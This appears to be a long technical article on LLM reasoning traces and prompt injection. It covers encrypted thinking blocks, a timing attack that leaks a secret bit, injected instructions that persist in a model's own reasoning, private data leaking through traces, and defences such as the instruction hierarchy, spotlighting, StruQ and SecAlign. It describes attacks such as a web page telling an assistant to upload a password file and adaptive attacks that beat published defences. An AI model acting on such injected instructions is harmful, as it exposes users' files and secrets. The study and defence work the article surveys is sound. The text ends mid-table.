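When the developer returns the block, the server uses K, N, H and C to check T. If the tag is correct, the server decrypts C and puts the trace back into the sequence. If someone has changed the ciphertext or the protected header, the check fails and the server discards the result. Without K, nobody can read P or compute a valid tag for a trace of their own.

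The evidence for this structure comes from experiments with the interfaces by the cryptographer behind the blog post. The random-looking part of the block grew when the model reasoned for longer, and changing any of it caused an error. OpenAI's block for GPT-5.5 resembled Fernet, a published format for encrypted tokens, but the post's diagram of it is partly a guess. Anthropic's block had several opaque fields that depended on one another, so the server rejected any mixture of fields from different blocks. Other parts of the block could change without an error. The block's field is named `signature`, but the cryptographer found no digital signature in it. Its 12-byte nonces suggested one of two common encryption schemes, GCM or ChaCha, and the cryptographer thought nonces of that length were probably a bit too short. A short random nonce is more likely to repeat when one key encrypts a very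 large number of blocks, and a repeated nonce can break the protection in such schemes.

Encryption hides the trace's contents but not its length, which the same post shows can reveal a secret. An application's instructions contained a secret byte that the model was not allowed to disclose. The attacker asked the model to do a short calculation if a particular bit of the byte was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit, the amount of reasoning correlated with the bit's value. Response time did too, so the attack could also work against a user-facing chat window that doesn't expose the encrypted block. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the model reasoning about the secret at all.

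Authenticated encryption also doesn't prove that a block belongs to the conversation it arrives in. The tag shows that someone with the key encrypted this trace with this header. If nothing in the header identifies the conversation, the block is equally valid in another one. A provider could include a fingerprint of all the preceding messages in the protected header. Any change to the history would then make the tag check fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added checks with this effect to their newest models.

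A tool call in Gemini 3's history may not have been generated by Gemini, even where a signature is required. Google documents two fixed placeholder values that a developer can put in the signature field to skip the check. They are meant for tool calls made by the developer's own software or written by another model, though Google discourages using them.

### Injected instructions that outlast their turn

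Even a genuine block in its original place can contain bad reasoning. Suppose the hidden instruction on the railway page partly succeeds, and the model writes in reasoning B that uploading the password file is part of the job and that it will do it later. The provider encrypts this note along with the rest of the trace.

Then the user asks about Sunday trains. Under the drop rule, the note is gone, but the page is still in the history, so the model receives the instruction again as tool output. Under the keep-all rule, it receives the instruction twice, once as tool output and once as its own plan. Ye and colleagues argue that models trust their own reasoning, so the plan is probably more dangerous.

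The difference between dropping and keeping earlier reasoning grows if the application deletes old tool output to save space. If earlier reasoning is dropped, an instruction injected through a web page disappears along with the page, unless the summary repeated it. If all reasoning is kept, the plan the model formed from that instruction remains after the page is deleted, and the sequence may no longer contain any sign that the plan came from a third party.

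This account of persistence is inferred from the retention rules rather than from experiments, but some evidence supports it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide to the checks on returned blocks, advises developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the text first appears. It gives the same advice for passwords and personal data. This advice makes sense only if later reasoning can retain what the deleted text contained. In Ronacher's test of malformed edit commands, removing earlier thinking blocks halved Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate. The fault was accidental and not an attack, but the result shows that old reasoning can affect later actions. Panfilov and colleagues could plant reasoning in a past turn only on models that keep old reasoning, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series.

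Keeping the reasoning could also help the defender. If reasoning B instead records that the page contains a suspicious command the model should ignore, the keep-all rule preserves that warning. Under the drop rule, the model has to judge the page again on every turn, which gives the attacker more chances to succeed. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the model recognises the injection when it first reads the page.

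Developers can't search an encrypted trace for injected text, which makes it harder to clean up. Anthropic's advice avoids this problem by discarding all the later reasoning, useful or not. On Claude models that check the preceding history, changing the page but keeping the later reasoning blocks can cause an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the server drop the affected blocks instead.

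From GPT-6.2 on, if a developer rewrites an earlier tool result, OpenAI's server removes the reasoning that came after it. Deleting a whole item without editing the others does not by itself have this effect, which developers could easily miss. Replacing the text of the railway page with a blank therefore also removes the model's plan, but deleting the entire tool result may leave the plan in place. If OpenAI stores the conversation, the developer can instead continue from the last response before the model received the page.

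Switching to another model does not reliably remove the plan. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, which can't read Fable's blocks, the plan drops out of the sequence. But the server doesn't alter the developer's copy of the history, so the plan re-enters the sequence when the conversation returns to Fable 5.1.

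## What users and developers are shown

A user of the railway assistant will probably never see the model's reasoning about the hidden instruction, and the developer may not either. The provider decides how much of the reasoning to send the developer in readable form, and the developer then decides how much of that to show the user.

In late 2026, a developer may receive reasoning in any of these forms:

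- Raw text. Anyone who runs an open model, such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek's models, can read the whole trace.
- A reasoning summary. A second model writes a shortened account of the trace.
- An empty field. The developer gets a reasoning block with an encrypted copy of the trace and no readable text.
- A redacted block. The provider withholds part of the reasoning for safety, whatever display the developer has chosen.
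- A progress note. Between tool calls, the model writes a sentence or two about what it has found and what it will do next.

### Anthropic's display settings

Developers who use Claude choose between three values of a `display` setting.

| Setting | Reasoning | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | A summary | A summary that looks the same as a reasoning summary |
| `omitted` | An empty field | An empty field |
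| `updates` (in beta) | An empty field | Short readable text |

None of these returns the raw trace, so guides that describe Claude as returning its reasoning word for word are out of date. Summaries were the default up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Since Opus 4.7 the default has been `omitted`, so developers who don't change the setting get no readable reasoning. Anthropic recommends `omitted` for applications that don't display reasoning, mainly because the answer starts to appear sooner. Anthropic charges for the full trace either way.

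On the next request, the model that did the reasoning gets back its full trace, not the summary, so a bad summary can mislead readers but not that model.

Newer models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, write progress notes for the person watching. The model writes at most one note before each tool call and can skip it. It writes fewer at high effort settings and in long chains of tool calls. Even these notes reach the developer as summaries, though the model gets the full text back on the next request.

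A user could also ask the model to print its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic may refuse this request on Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable models, and it labels the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. The refusal is needed because encryption doesn't stop the model from reading its earlier reasoning, which it has to do to use that reasoning, so it could also copy it into the answer. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted traces "semi-hidden" for this reason.

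### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning from its hosted models either. Developers get a summary only if they ask for one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary is several times longer than the answer, and describes the model considering whether to mention the city's charm before deciding to answer directly.

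OpenAI treats progress notes as ordinary visible output, while Anthropic puts them in thinking blocks. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a `phase` label marks each assistant message as commentary or final answer. If the developer's software loses the label, the system can treat a note as the final answer. ChatGPT users see a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a model that also blocks harmful content.

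Google returns only the final output by default, but developers can turn on summaries of the model's reasoning. Even then, the summary may be missing if the request was simple or the reasoning was an image. The newer Japanese edition of Google's guide, *Gemini の思考*, gives the same rules for models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers also complained about missing summaries from the older o3 model. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, called this expected behaviour, particularly in requests that included tools. Those are the requests for which a developer would most want a summary. The reply recommended leaving the tools out, which isn't possible for an assistant that fetches web pages. It also mentioned an improved summary system for GPT-5 and a plan to extend that system to o3.

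### Why providers hide reasoning

A competitor can train its own model on another company's traces, a practice called distillation. Panfilov and colleagues explain that traces let the model being trained imitate every step of the work rather than only the final answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused several competing labs of large-scale distillation in February 2026. In 2024, OpenAI named competitive advantage as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic's guide says only that summaries prevent misuse.

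OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, also gives safety as a reason for showing users only summaries. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers not to show traces to users because the traces may contain harmful content and private instructions. Panfilov and colleagues found an example of harmful content in Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. They asked it to think about which cars are easy to steal and why, but to output only advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the trace, which they recovered by replaying the encrypted block to a weaker model, named vulnerable makes and the methods thieves use.

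The last argument, which OpenAI made for o1, is that training a trace to look good makes it less useful for monitoring. Panfilov and colleagues give a similar warning, citing later OpenAI research. A company that displays reasoning has a motive to train it to look good, but it can display reasoning without doing so.

These reasons justify hiding reasoning from different people. A developer already knows the private instructions, so protecting them justifies hiding the trace only from users. Harmful content is also mostly a reason to hide it from users, unless the developer is the one looking for that content, as in the car example. OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss follows this division. Developers can read everything, and users should get a filtered summary. That leaves preventing copying as the main reason to hide traces from developers.

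### The case for showing it

People who can read a model's reasoning can check what happened. If an assistant uploads the wrong file, its developer needs to know whether it misread the request or followed instructions on a web page. Google recommends reading summaries of the reasoning to understand failures. Panfilov and colleagues add that users lose track of their data when a model uses their passwords or personal details in a reasoning trace they can't read.

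Access to raw reasoning also helps researchers. OpenAI describes the raw reasoning of gpt-oss as meant for analysis and safety research. Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial interests aside, showing users the unredacted reasoning would be better for safety, because many users could notice problems that a small group of researchers would miss. They suggest that providers consider eventually turning off encryption for older models. They also ask whether traces need to be kept at all, since providers could delete the reasoning after each turn and never return it, as some models already allow.

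The argument most relevant to prompt injection is that the model reasons before it calls a tool. A plan to upload the password file may therefore be readable before the model issues the upload command, and a person or an automated check could then stop the job. However, the model can also issue a command without first mentioning where the idea came from. A developer who receives only a summary of the reasoning also depends on the summary including the plan.

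### How far summaries can be trusted

A summary leaves out most of the trace. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical GPT-5.4 mini summary was about 592 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the reasoning it summarized. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas.

Panfilov and colleagues found a summary that left out what was probably the most important fact, that the model had recognised the problem and stated the answer before calculating anything. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME about the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The summary describes the model methodically applying the law of cosines, noticing that two of the triangles have right angles, and setting up coordinates. The decoded trace begins with the model recognising a known competition problem and stating the correct answer, 60. The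 model then does some geometry, misremembers which year's competition the problem came from, and considers a wrong answer.

Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the model had worked out the answer. A teacher or researcher testing mathematical ability needs to distinguish solving a problem from remembering its answer.

Summaries can also make reasoning look more orderly than it is. Some of the GPT-5 reasoning that the researchers decoded was in clipped, broken phrases that are hard to follow. A fluent summary would hide this from the reader.

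The researchers report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no rate, so the AIME case shows only that the problem exists. Their decoded text was also transcribed by another model, and they could not compare it with the original, although the lengths matched closely for most traces, which makes large omissions or additions unlikely. Even a perfect summary would inherit the faults of the trace, which may itself be misleading about how the model reached its answer.

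These examples concern mathematics and style, but the same kind of omission would matter for an injection like the one in the railway example. The model might accept the upload as part of its job in one sentence of a long trace about train times, and a summary that kept the main ideas could easily drop that sentence.

### Private data in the trace

Models repeat personal information in their reasoning even when their instructions forbid it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave open models invented user profiles with 26 items each, such as name, age and health conditions. The models had to decide whether to share an item in a given situation, for instance a user's age when booking a restaurant. They were instructed to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

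Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, and the other seven did so in roughly 1% or less. Private data seems to appear in traces because the model recalls it by writing it down, for example when a question is about the user's age. Removing the values from the traces afterwards made the models less useful.

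Increasing the amount of reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens in three models improved the answers' privacy score by about 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces containing private data by about 12 points. After going over the data at greater length, the models were less likely to share any of it in their answers, including data they should have shared.

Data in the trace can also leak into the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly declined to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible answer, said the user was 41, and declined a second time. A simple prompt injection could get models to reveal their traces.

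*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether newer models would disclose protected records about other people. The share of complete replies with protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 3% to 49% across four model families. Turning reasoning on for Qwen3 8B cut leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something when the reasoning was counted too. Instructing models not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

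These tests used open models. Hosted models do the same, but their users can't see it. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the reasoning in 6,708 publicly posted agent sessions and found at least one real sensitive item in 4.9% of them. Sessions from genuine users contained 62 API keys (passwords used by programs) and 33 ordinary passwords. Of the 704 sensitive items in those users' reasoning traces, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

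Some of these leaks happened when users were trying to be careful. When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a session before publishing it, the model listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove. The user then published a transcript whose visible text was clean but whose encrypted reasoning blocks still contained the secrets. Panfilov and colleagues advise deleting all reasoning blocks before sharing a session that involved private information.

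### Length and timing

The length of hidden reasoning and the response time also reveal information about it. The cryptographer Matthew Green used them to infer a secret in an 80-trial experiment for Cryptography Engineering. Leaving the reasoning field empty doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens the model used so that customers can be charged for them. Even if they hid the count, users could still measure the response time.

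The attack needs many requests and works only if the secret is in the model's instructions. Green also tried to extract the providers' own standing instructions through the developer interfaces, but concluded that there were none. The models generated claims that such instructions existed and, when Green pressed for them, generated plausible but made-up ones.

OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce the reported problem. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green thinks the only real fix would be for a model to apply a policy before reasoning about a secret, but notes that applying the policy often takes reasoning too. Developers can avoid the problem by not giving the model secrets it doesn't need.

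### Rebuilding reasoning from answers

Hiding traces doesn't fully prevent copying either. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the missing reasoning from what a provider does reveal. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected questions, traces and answers from an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and wrote summaries in the style of GPT-5.4 mini's. They then trained an "inversion" model to produce the trace from the question, summary and answer.
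2. They put 10,000 other questions to GPT-5.4 mini, and the inversion model wrote an invented trace for each answer.
3. They trained two small student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the invented traces and the real answers.

The students were tested on MATH500, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

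| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Its answers and rebuilt traces | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| The same, rebuilt without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
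| DeepSeek-R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training directly on what OpenAI reveals made both student models worse, so hiding the trace does defeat the simplest form of copying. Training on traces rebuilt from the same material improved them, and querying GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. Withholding the summaries as well reduced the gains and eliminated Llama's on JEEBench.

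The last row weakens the result. DeepSeek-R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and Llama improved more after training on R1's own freely available traces than on the rebuilt ones, so an attacker with access to R1 had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini. The method helped more when the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker open model. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on the weak model's traces, and 31.6% after training on traces that an inversion model built from GPT-5.4 mini's output. A competitor trying to catch up with a leading model is closer to this second case.

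Genuine traces are still worth protecting. In a separate test, the researchers treated R1 as the model to copy so they could compare rebuilt traces with real ones. With the weak model as the starting point, Qwen reached 36.3% on JEEBench from rebuilt traces and 43.7% from real ones. Rebuilding also recovers an ability, but the invented traces don't have to match what the model actually wrote, so they can't reliably reveal a password or a hidden plan.

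### Who could see the plan to upload the file

Suppose the instruction on the railway page leads the model to write in its reasoning that uploading the password file is part of the job. The model then issues the upload command and gives the user a normal summary of the article.

| Who is looking | Hosted Claude model, default display | Same model with reasoning summaries on | Open model on the developer's own server |
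|---|---|---|---|
| User | The article summary | The article summary, and the reasoning summary if the application displays it | Whatever the developer displays |
| Developer | The page's code, the upload command and an empty reasoning field | The same, with a reasoning summary that may not mention the plan | The full trace, the page's code and the command |
| Provider | The full trace and everything else in the sequence | The same | Nothing |

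Only the provider of a hosted model can read the model's full reasoning trace, and the provider can run automated checks on it. If a customer forbids data retention, the provider has the trace only while processing the request.

The developer's best evidence is the upload command, which the application must receive in readable form to run. A rule that blocks uploads of private files therefore works even if the model's reasoning is hidden. But the developer can't tell from the command why the model issued it.

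The user might get a warning from progress notes if the application displays them and the model writes one before the upload. But the model would already be treating the upload as part of its task, so it might describe the upload as routine.

Hidden reasoning can also conceal a failed attack. If the model recognises an injected instruction as hostile and ignores it, it may mention this only in its reasoning. The user sees an ordinary summary of the article and has no reason to avoid the page next time.

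## Ranking and separating roles as a defence

A rule that blocks uploads of private files protects the railway user however the model interprets the page. Providers also want the model itself to refuse the upload, so they train it to rank instructions by source. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted role.

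### Who may give the model orders

For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Its Model Spec uses a finer scheme that gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec listed six levels.

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
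| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the application |
| User | Instructions from the end user |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool output, quoted text, attached files and images |

The two schemes treat the assistant differently. Harmony ranks its messages above tool output, while the Model Spec gives neither any authority.

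On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganisation of the Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog also lists an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its hierarchy. The order is essentially the same, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes a change to a related rule, which says the model should limit the side effects of its actions. The 2025 examples of side effects include sending sensitive data to a website. The rule has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it.

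Text that has no authority by default can be given some. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's README files, because the user would want that. Under the 2025 text, the model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask first if an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases it should make its best guess and say so prominently. A file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

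One of OpenAI's examples shows how much judgement this takes. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has added instructions to the wiki page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The user delegated authority to the page, so the assistant can't reject its instructions just because they arrived as tool output. It has to notice that the added instructions are out of place and ask the user about them.

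*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an even simpler case, in which an email asks when the next model will be released. The email has the role label "tool" whether the user wants a summary of the inbox or replies to new emails. For a summary, the email is only text to summarise, but for replies it becomes a request to disclose the release date, which the system message may forbid.

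### An instruction that conflicts with nothing

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the ranking from the system message, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

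A lower role can therefore narrow the choice of responses but never override a higher role. If the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user demands it, no response satisfies both, so the model disregards the user's demand.

This rule gives the wrong result if applied literally to the railway page. The user asked for a summary, and the page contains an instruction to upload the password file. A response that does both satisfies both, so the rule doesn't exclude the page's instruction. It would do so only if the user's request also forbade anything the user didn't ask for. Kariyappa and Suh include this in their definition, under which an action conflicts with higher instructions if it goes beyond what those instructions authorise. OpenAI avoids the problem in the Model Spec by giving tool output no authority by default, but then has to allow exceptions such as the README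 file.

### The rank of the model's own reasoning

In Harmony, reasoning is part of the assistant role, so it formally ranks below the user and above tools. The 2025 wording of the Model Spec treats reasoning as an assistant message, which has no authority. The spec also describes the hidden chain of thought as guiding the model's behaviour, and instructs the model not to let its own earlier messages change how it interprets higher-level rules.

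These statements are compatible as long as the reasoning only works out what other people's instructions require. But the model also applies the hierarchy in its reasoning, where it identifies the instructions, attributes each to a source and decides which takes priority. Suppose the trace contains the false claim that the user has approved the upload. This claim changes what the model takes the user's instruction to be, rather than competing with that instruction, so even a model that ranks the roles perfectly will upload the file.

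Moving reasoning to the bottom of the order wouldn't solve this, because a model that gave its own conclusions no weight couldn't act on the conclusion that a page is hostile. Research on the hierarchy mostly doesn't address where reasoning should rank. The order that Guo and colleagues train omits the assistant's messages. Kariyappa and Suh rank the conversation history between the user and tools, but treat the current reasoning as the process that applies the order rather than as a source within it.

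### Training a model to follow the order

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not write a reasoning trace, on generated examples. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never received those that conflicted. Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training.

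Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini, which does reason before answering. They identify several reasons such training goes wrong. A model may fail an example because the task is hard rather than because it misranked the instructions. If another model grades the answers, the model in training can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. And a model can get a high score by refusing everything that mentions a password.

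The dataset consists of tasks that would be easy if their instructions didn't conflict. Each has a trusted instruction, such as never to output a certain PIN or always to include the word "kiwi", an empty slot for a less trusted message, and a short program that checks the answer. An attacking model without safety training writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and uses the program's result to revise the message until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then trains on the resulting conflict. The attacks become harder as GPT-5-Mini improves, although the attacking model stays the same.

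Some tasks look forbidden but are harmless, such as revealing a password that the system message says is not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 hierarchy tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
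| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers that won against o1's | 71% | 66% |

The internal injection test uses a fixed set of attacks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The lower chat score is a real drawback, though mathematics and science scores hardly changed. The attacker could only write into a message from a less trusted role, so the training doesn't cover text that gets into the model's reasoning.

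### Where reasoning models still fail

Kariyappa and Suh compared the answers of three reasoning models with their traces, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. They took conflicts from an existing test, IHEval, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user's conflicting request. Each distance had 541 examples about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about protecting secrets. For each failure, they checked whether the reasoning in the trace missed an instruction, misjudged which one should take priority, or was correct even though the model then broke the rule.

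Models generally failed more often when the conflicting instructions were farther apart, but the cause depended on the model. In conflicts over formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly misjudged the conflict when the instructions were close together, and increasingly missed the system's instruction as they got farther apart. In tests of protecting secrets, it usually found the right instructions but ranked them wrongly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to protect secrets, it had usually reasoned correctly first. In one such case, the system message contained an access code and forbade the model to output it. A user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

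The diagnoses for Claude presumably rest on summaries of its reasoning. These may omit a sentence that reversed a correct decision, so the fault could still lie in the reasoning. A program checked the answers, so there is no doubt that they were wrong.

A separate experiment suggests that models can often recognise the rules they fail to apply. The system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7% with one inserted exchange to zero with eight. When the researchers asked the same model whether the messages conflicted, or whether an answer broke the rule, it was right almost every time.

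These results are more about conversations than agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the tool tasks in IHEval supply ready-made tool calls and results, so the model never chooses a tool itself. The railway assistant has to choose its own tool calls, and its worst error would be one of those calls.

### Marking the untrusted text throughout

A role marker appears once at the start of a message, and a web page may run for thousands of tokens after it. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which makes all the untrusted text look different. The developer changes the text before the model receives it and explains the change in the system message, but doesn't modify the model.

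| Version | How "The station is open" reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | The same words between two markers chosen at random |
| Datamarking | The^station^is^open |
| Encoding | VGhlIHN0YXRpb24gaXMgb3Blbg== |

In tests on OpenAI's GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2% with little harm to task performance. Encoding separates the text most strongly, but it needs a model that decodes reliably, and weaker models made mistakes when decoding the content.

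The tests came before reasoning models, which may handle marked text differently. To summarise an encoded page, a model might first decode parts of it in its reasoning. The hidden instruction would then appear in the trace as plain text, without the marking, where the model is most likely to act on it. This risk is an inference from how the method works, and it is smaller for datamarking, which a model can read without decoding.

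Developers can also repeat the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, a technique called a sandwich defence. Guo and colleagues found that this helped the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly reduced its ability. After they trained the model on the hierarchy, several such additions reduced its ability more than they improved its robustness, and some made it less robust.

### Training on structured queries

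In StruQ (Chen et al., 2024), the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. Software puts reserved markers around each part and deletes any copies of the markers from the data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data and a correct answer that didn't follow it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) stresses this fine-tuning, because a model without it won't necessarily treat the marked data as data.

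Handwritten injections almost always failed against the trained models, but an automated attack that adjusted the injected text token by token succeeded more than half the time on a small Llama model.

SecAlign, from much of the same team, trains the model on two answers to each poisoned input, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected one, and teaches it to prefer the first. StruQ trains the model only to produce the good answer, whereas SecAlign also makes the bad answer less likely. SecAlign reduced the success rate of the tested attacks to below 10%, including optimised attacks much stronger than those used in training. Meta later released larger open models trained in this way, with a separate role for untrusted input.

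StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data but have no category for the model's reasoning. They train a model to ignore instructions in the data. A sentence there that contains no instruction but reads like the model's own conclusion is a different kind of input.

### What models learn in place of roles

A model that resists injections in a test may not have learned to recognise roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that attacks usually appear in the less trusted message in both training and testing, so a model can pass by recognising what attacks look like.

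The researchers tested this on a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned following Wallace and colleagues. The system message defined a service and the requests it should refuse. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits, either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system message, where it does. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74%, respectively. This suggests that the original model took some account of the sentence's position, while the fine-tuned model reacted to the sentence itself.

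Next they trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. For example, the system message might be an instruction to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message might be a question about humans living forever. The model should classify the question, not answer it. The training contained no attacks, so the model couldn't memorise any. The figures show how often it resisted four sets of attacks on a password check.

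| Training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| First training set | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With swapped examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The first training set seemed to work fairly well, but the model failed on some very simple attacks. When a user asked it to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted", it repeated the sentence, which opened the lock. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given in system messages during training, so the model followed such requests wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its responses hardly changed. The last row shows the results after they added swapped examples to the training data.

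The improved model relied on another substitute, distance from the start of the text. The researchers inserted a few general remarks, such as a reminder to be truthful, before the password rule. The model's success in applying the rule then fell from 100% to below 50% on one type of attack. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that mark each token's position. The model apparently gave special weight to whatever came first and treated everything after it alike, including the attacker's message. Many real system messages open with such general remarks.

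Further training examples reduced this fault too, but Wang and colleagues expect other shortcuts to remain after each fix. They think the markers are too weak a signal compared with such easy clues. Their models were small, wrote no reasoning and had to distinguish only two roles. A reasoning trace could add more clues, such as its habitual style or its position just before the answer.

### Putting the role into every token

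Wang and colleagues propose leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message starts at d + 9 instead of 9, where d is a fixed number. Tokens within each message keep their order, and the model learns during fine-tuning that a jump means a change of role. The researchers report that the model then separates roles substantially better.

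Other methods change the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the model. In instructional segment embedding, Wu and colleagues (2024) add a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its role. The application supplies the role of each part along with its text, and the developer fine-tunes the model with the new vectors. Average accuracy under attack rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on a test built from structured queries and up to 18.68 points on one built from the instruction hierarchy.

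ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2025), applies a fixed 90-degree rotation to the lists of numbers that represent data and leaves those for instructions unchanged. The rotation turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (−y, x), so the word "upload" enters the model as one list of numbers in a user's request and another in a web page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) groups ASIDE with segment embedding as a way to encode the separation in the model's input. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. ASIDE models were better at separating instructions from data and at resisting injections, even when their training contained no attacks.

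Both methods have an advantage over markers because the software assigns the signal according to where the text came from, so nothing an attacker types can alter it. However, ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, and segment embedding follows the ranks of the hierarchy, so neither gives reasoning a separate signal. A developer could add one, since the server can tell which tokens the model has just generated. The model would still have to learn to rely on that signal when the wording suggests another source, and Wang and colleagues' results show that it may not.

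### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Most of the low success rates above come from attacks written without regard to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero, and gave the attacker time to adapt. The twelve included spotlighting, the sandwich defence, StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign. Each attack method proposed an attack, scored the result and tried a better version. The proposals came from gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search run by a language model, or people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

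Guo and colleagues found that newer training defends better against human attackers, in a test with 127 paid testers. Each tester could revise an attack repeatedly, and the bounty for a typical combination of system and task was $510, shared among those who succeeded. In one condition, a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations.

| System | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
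|---|---|---|---|
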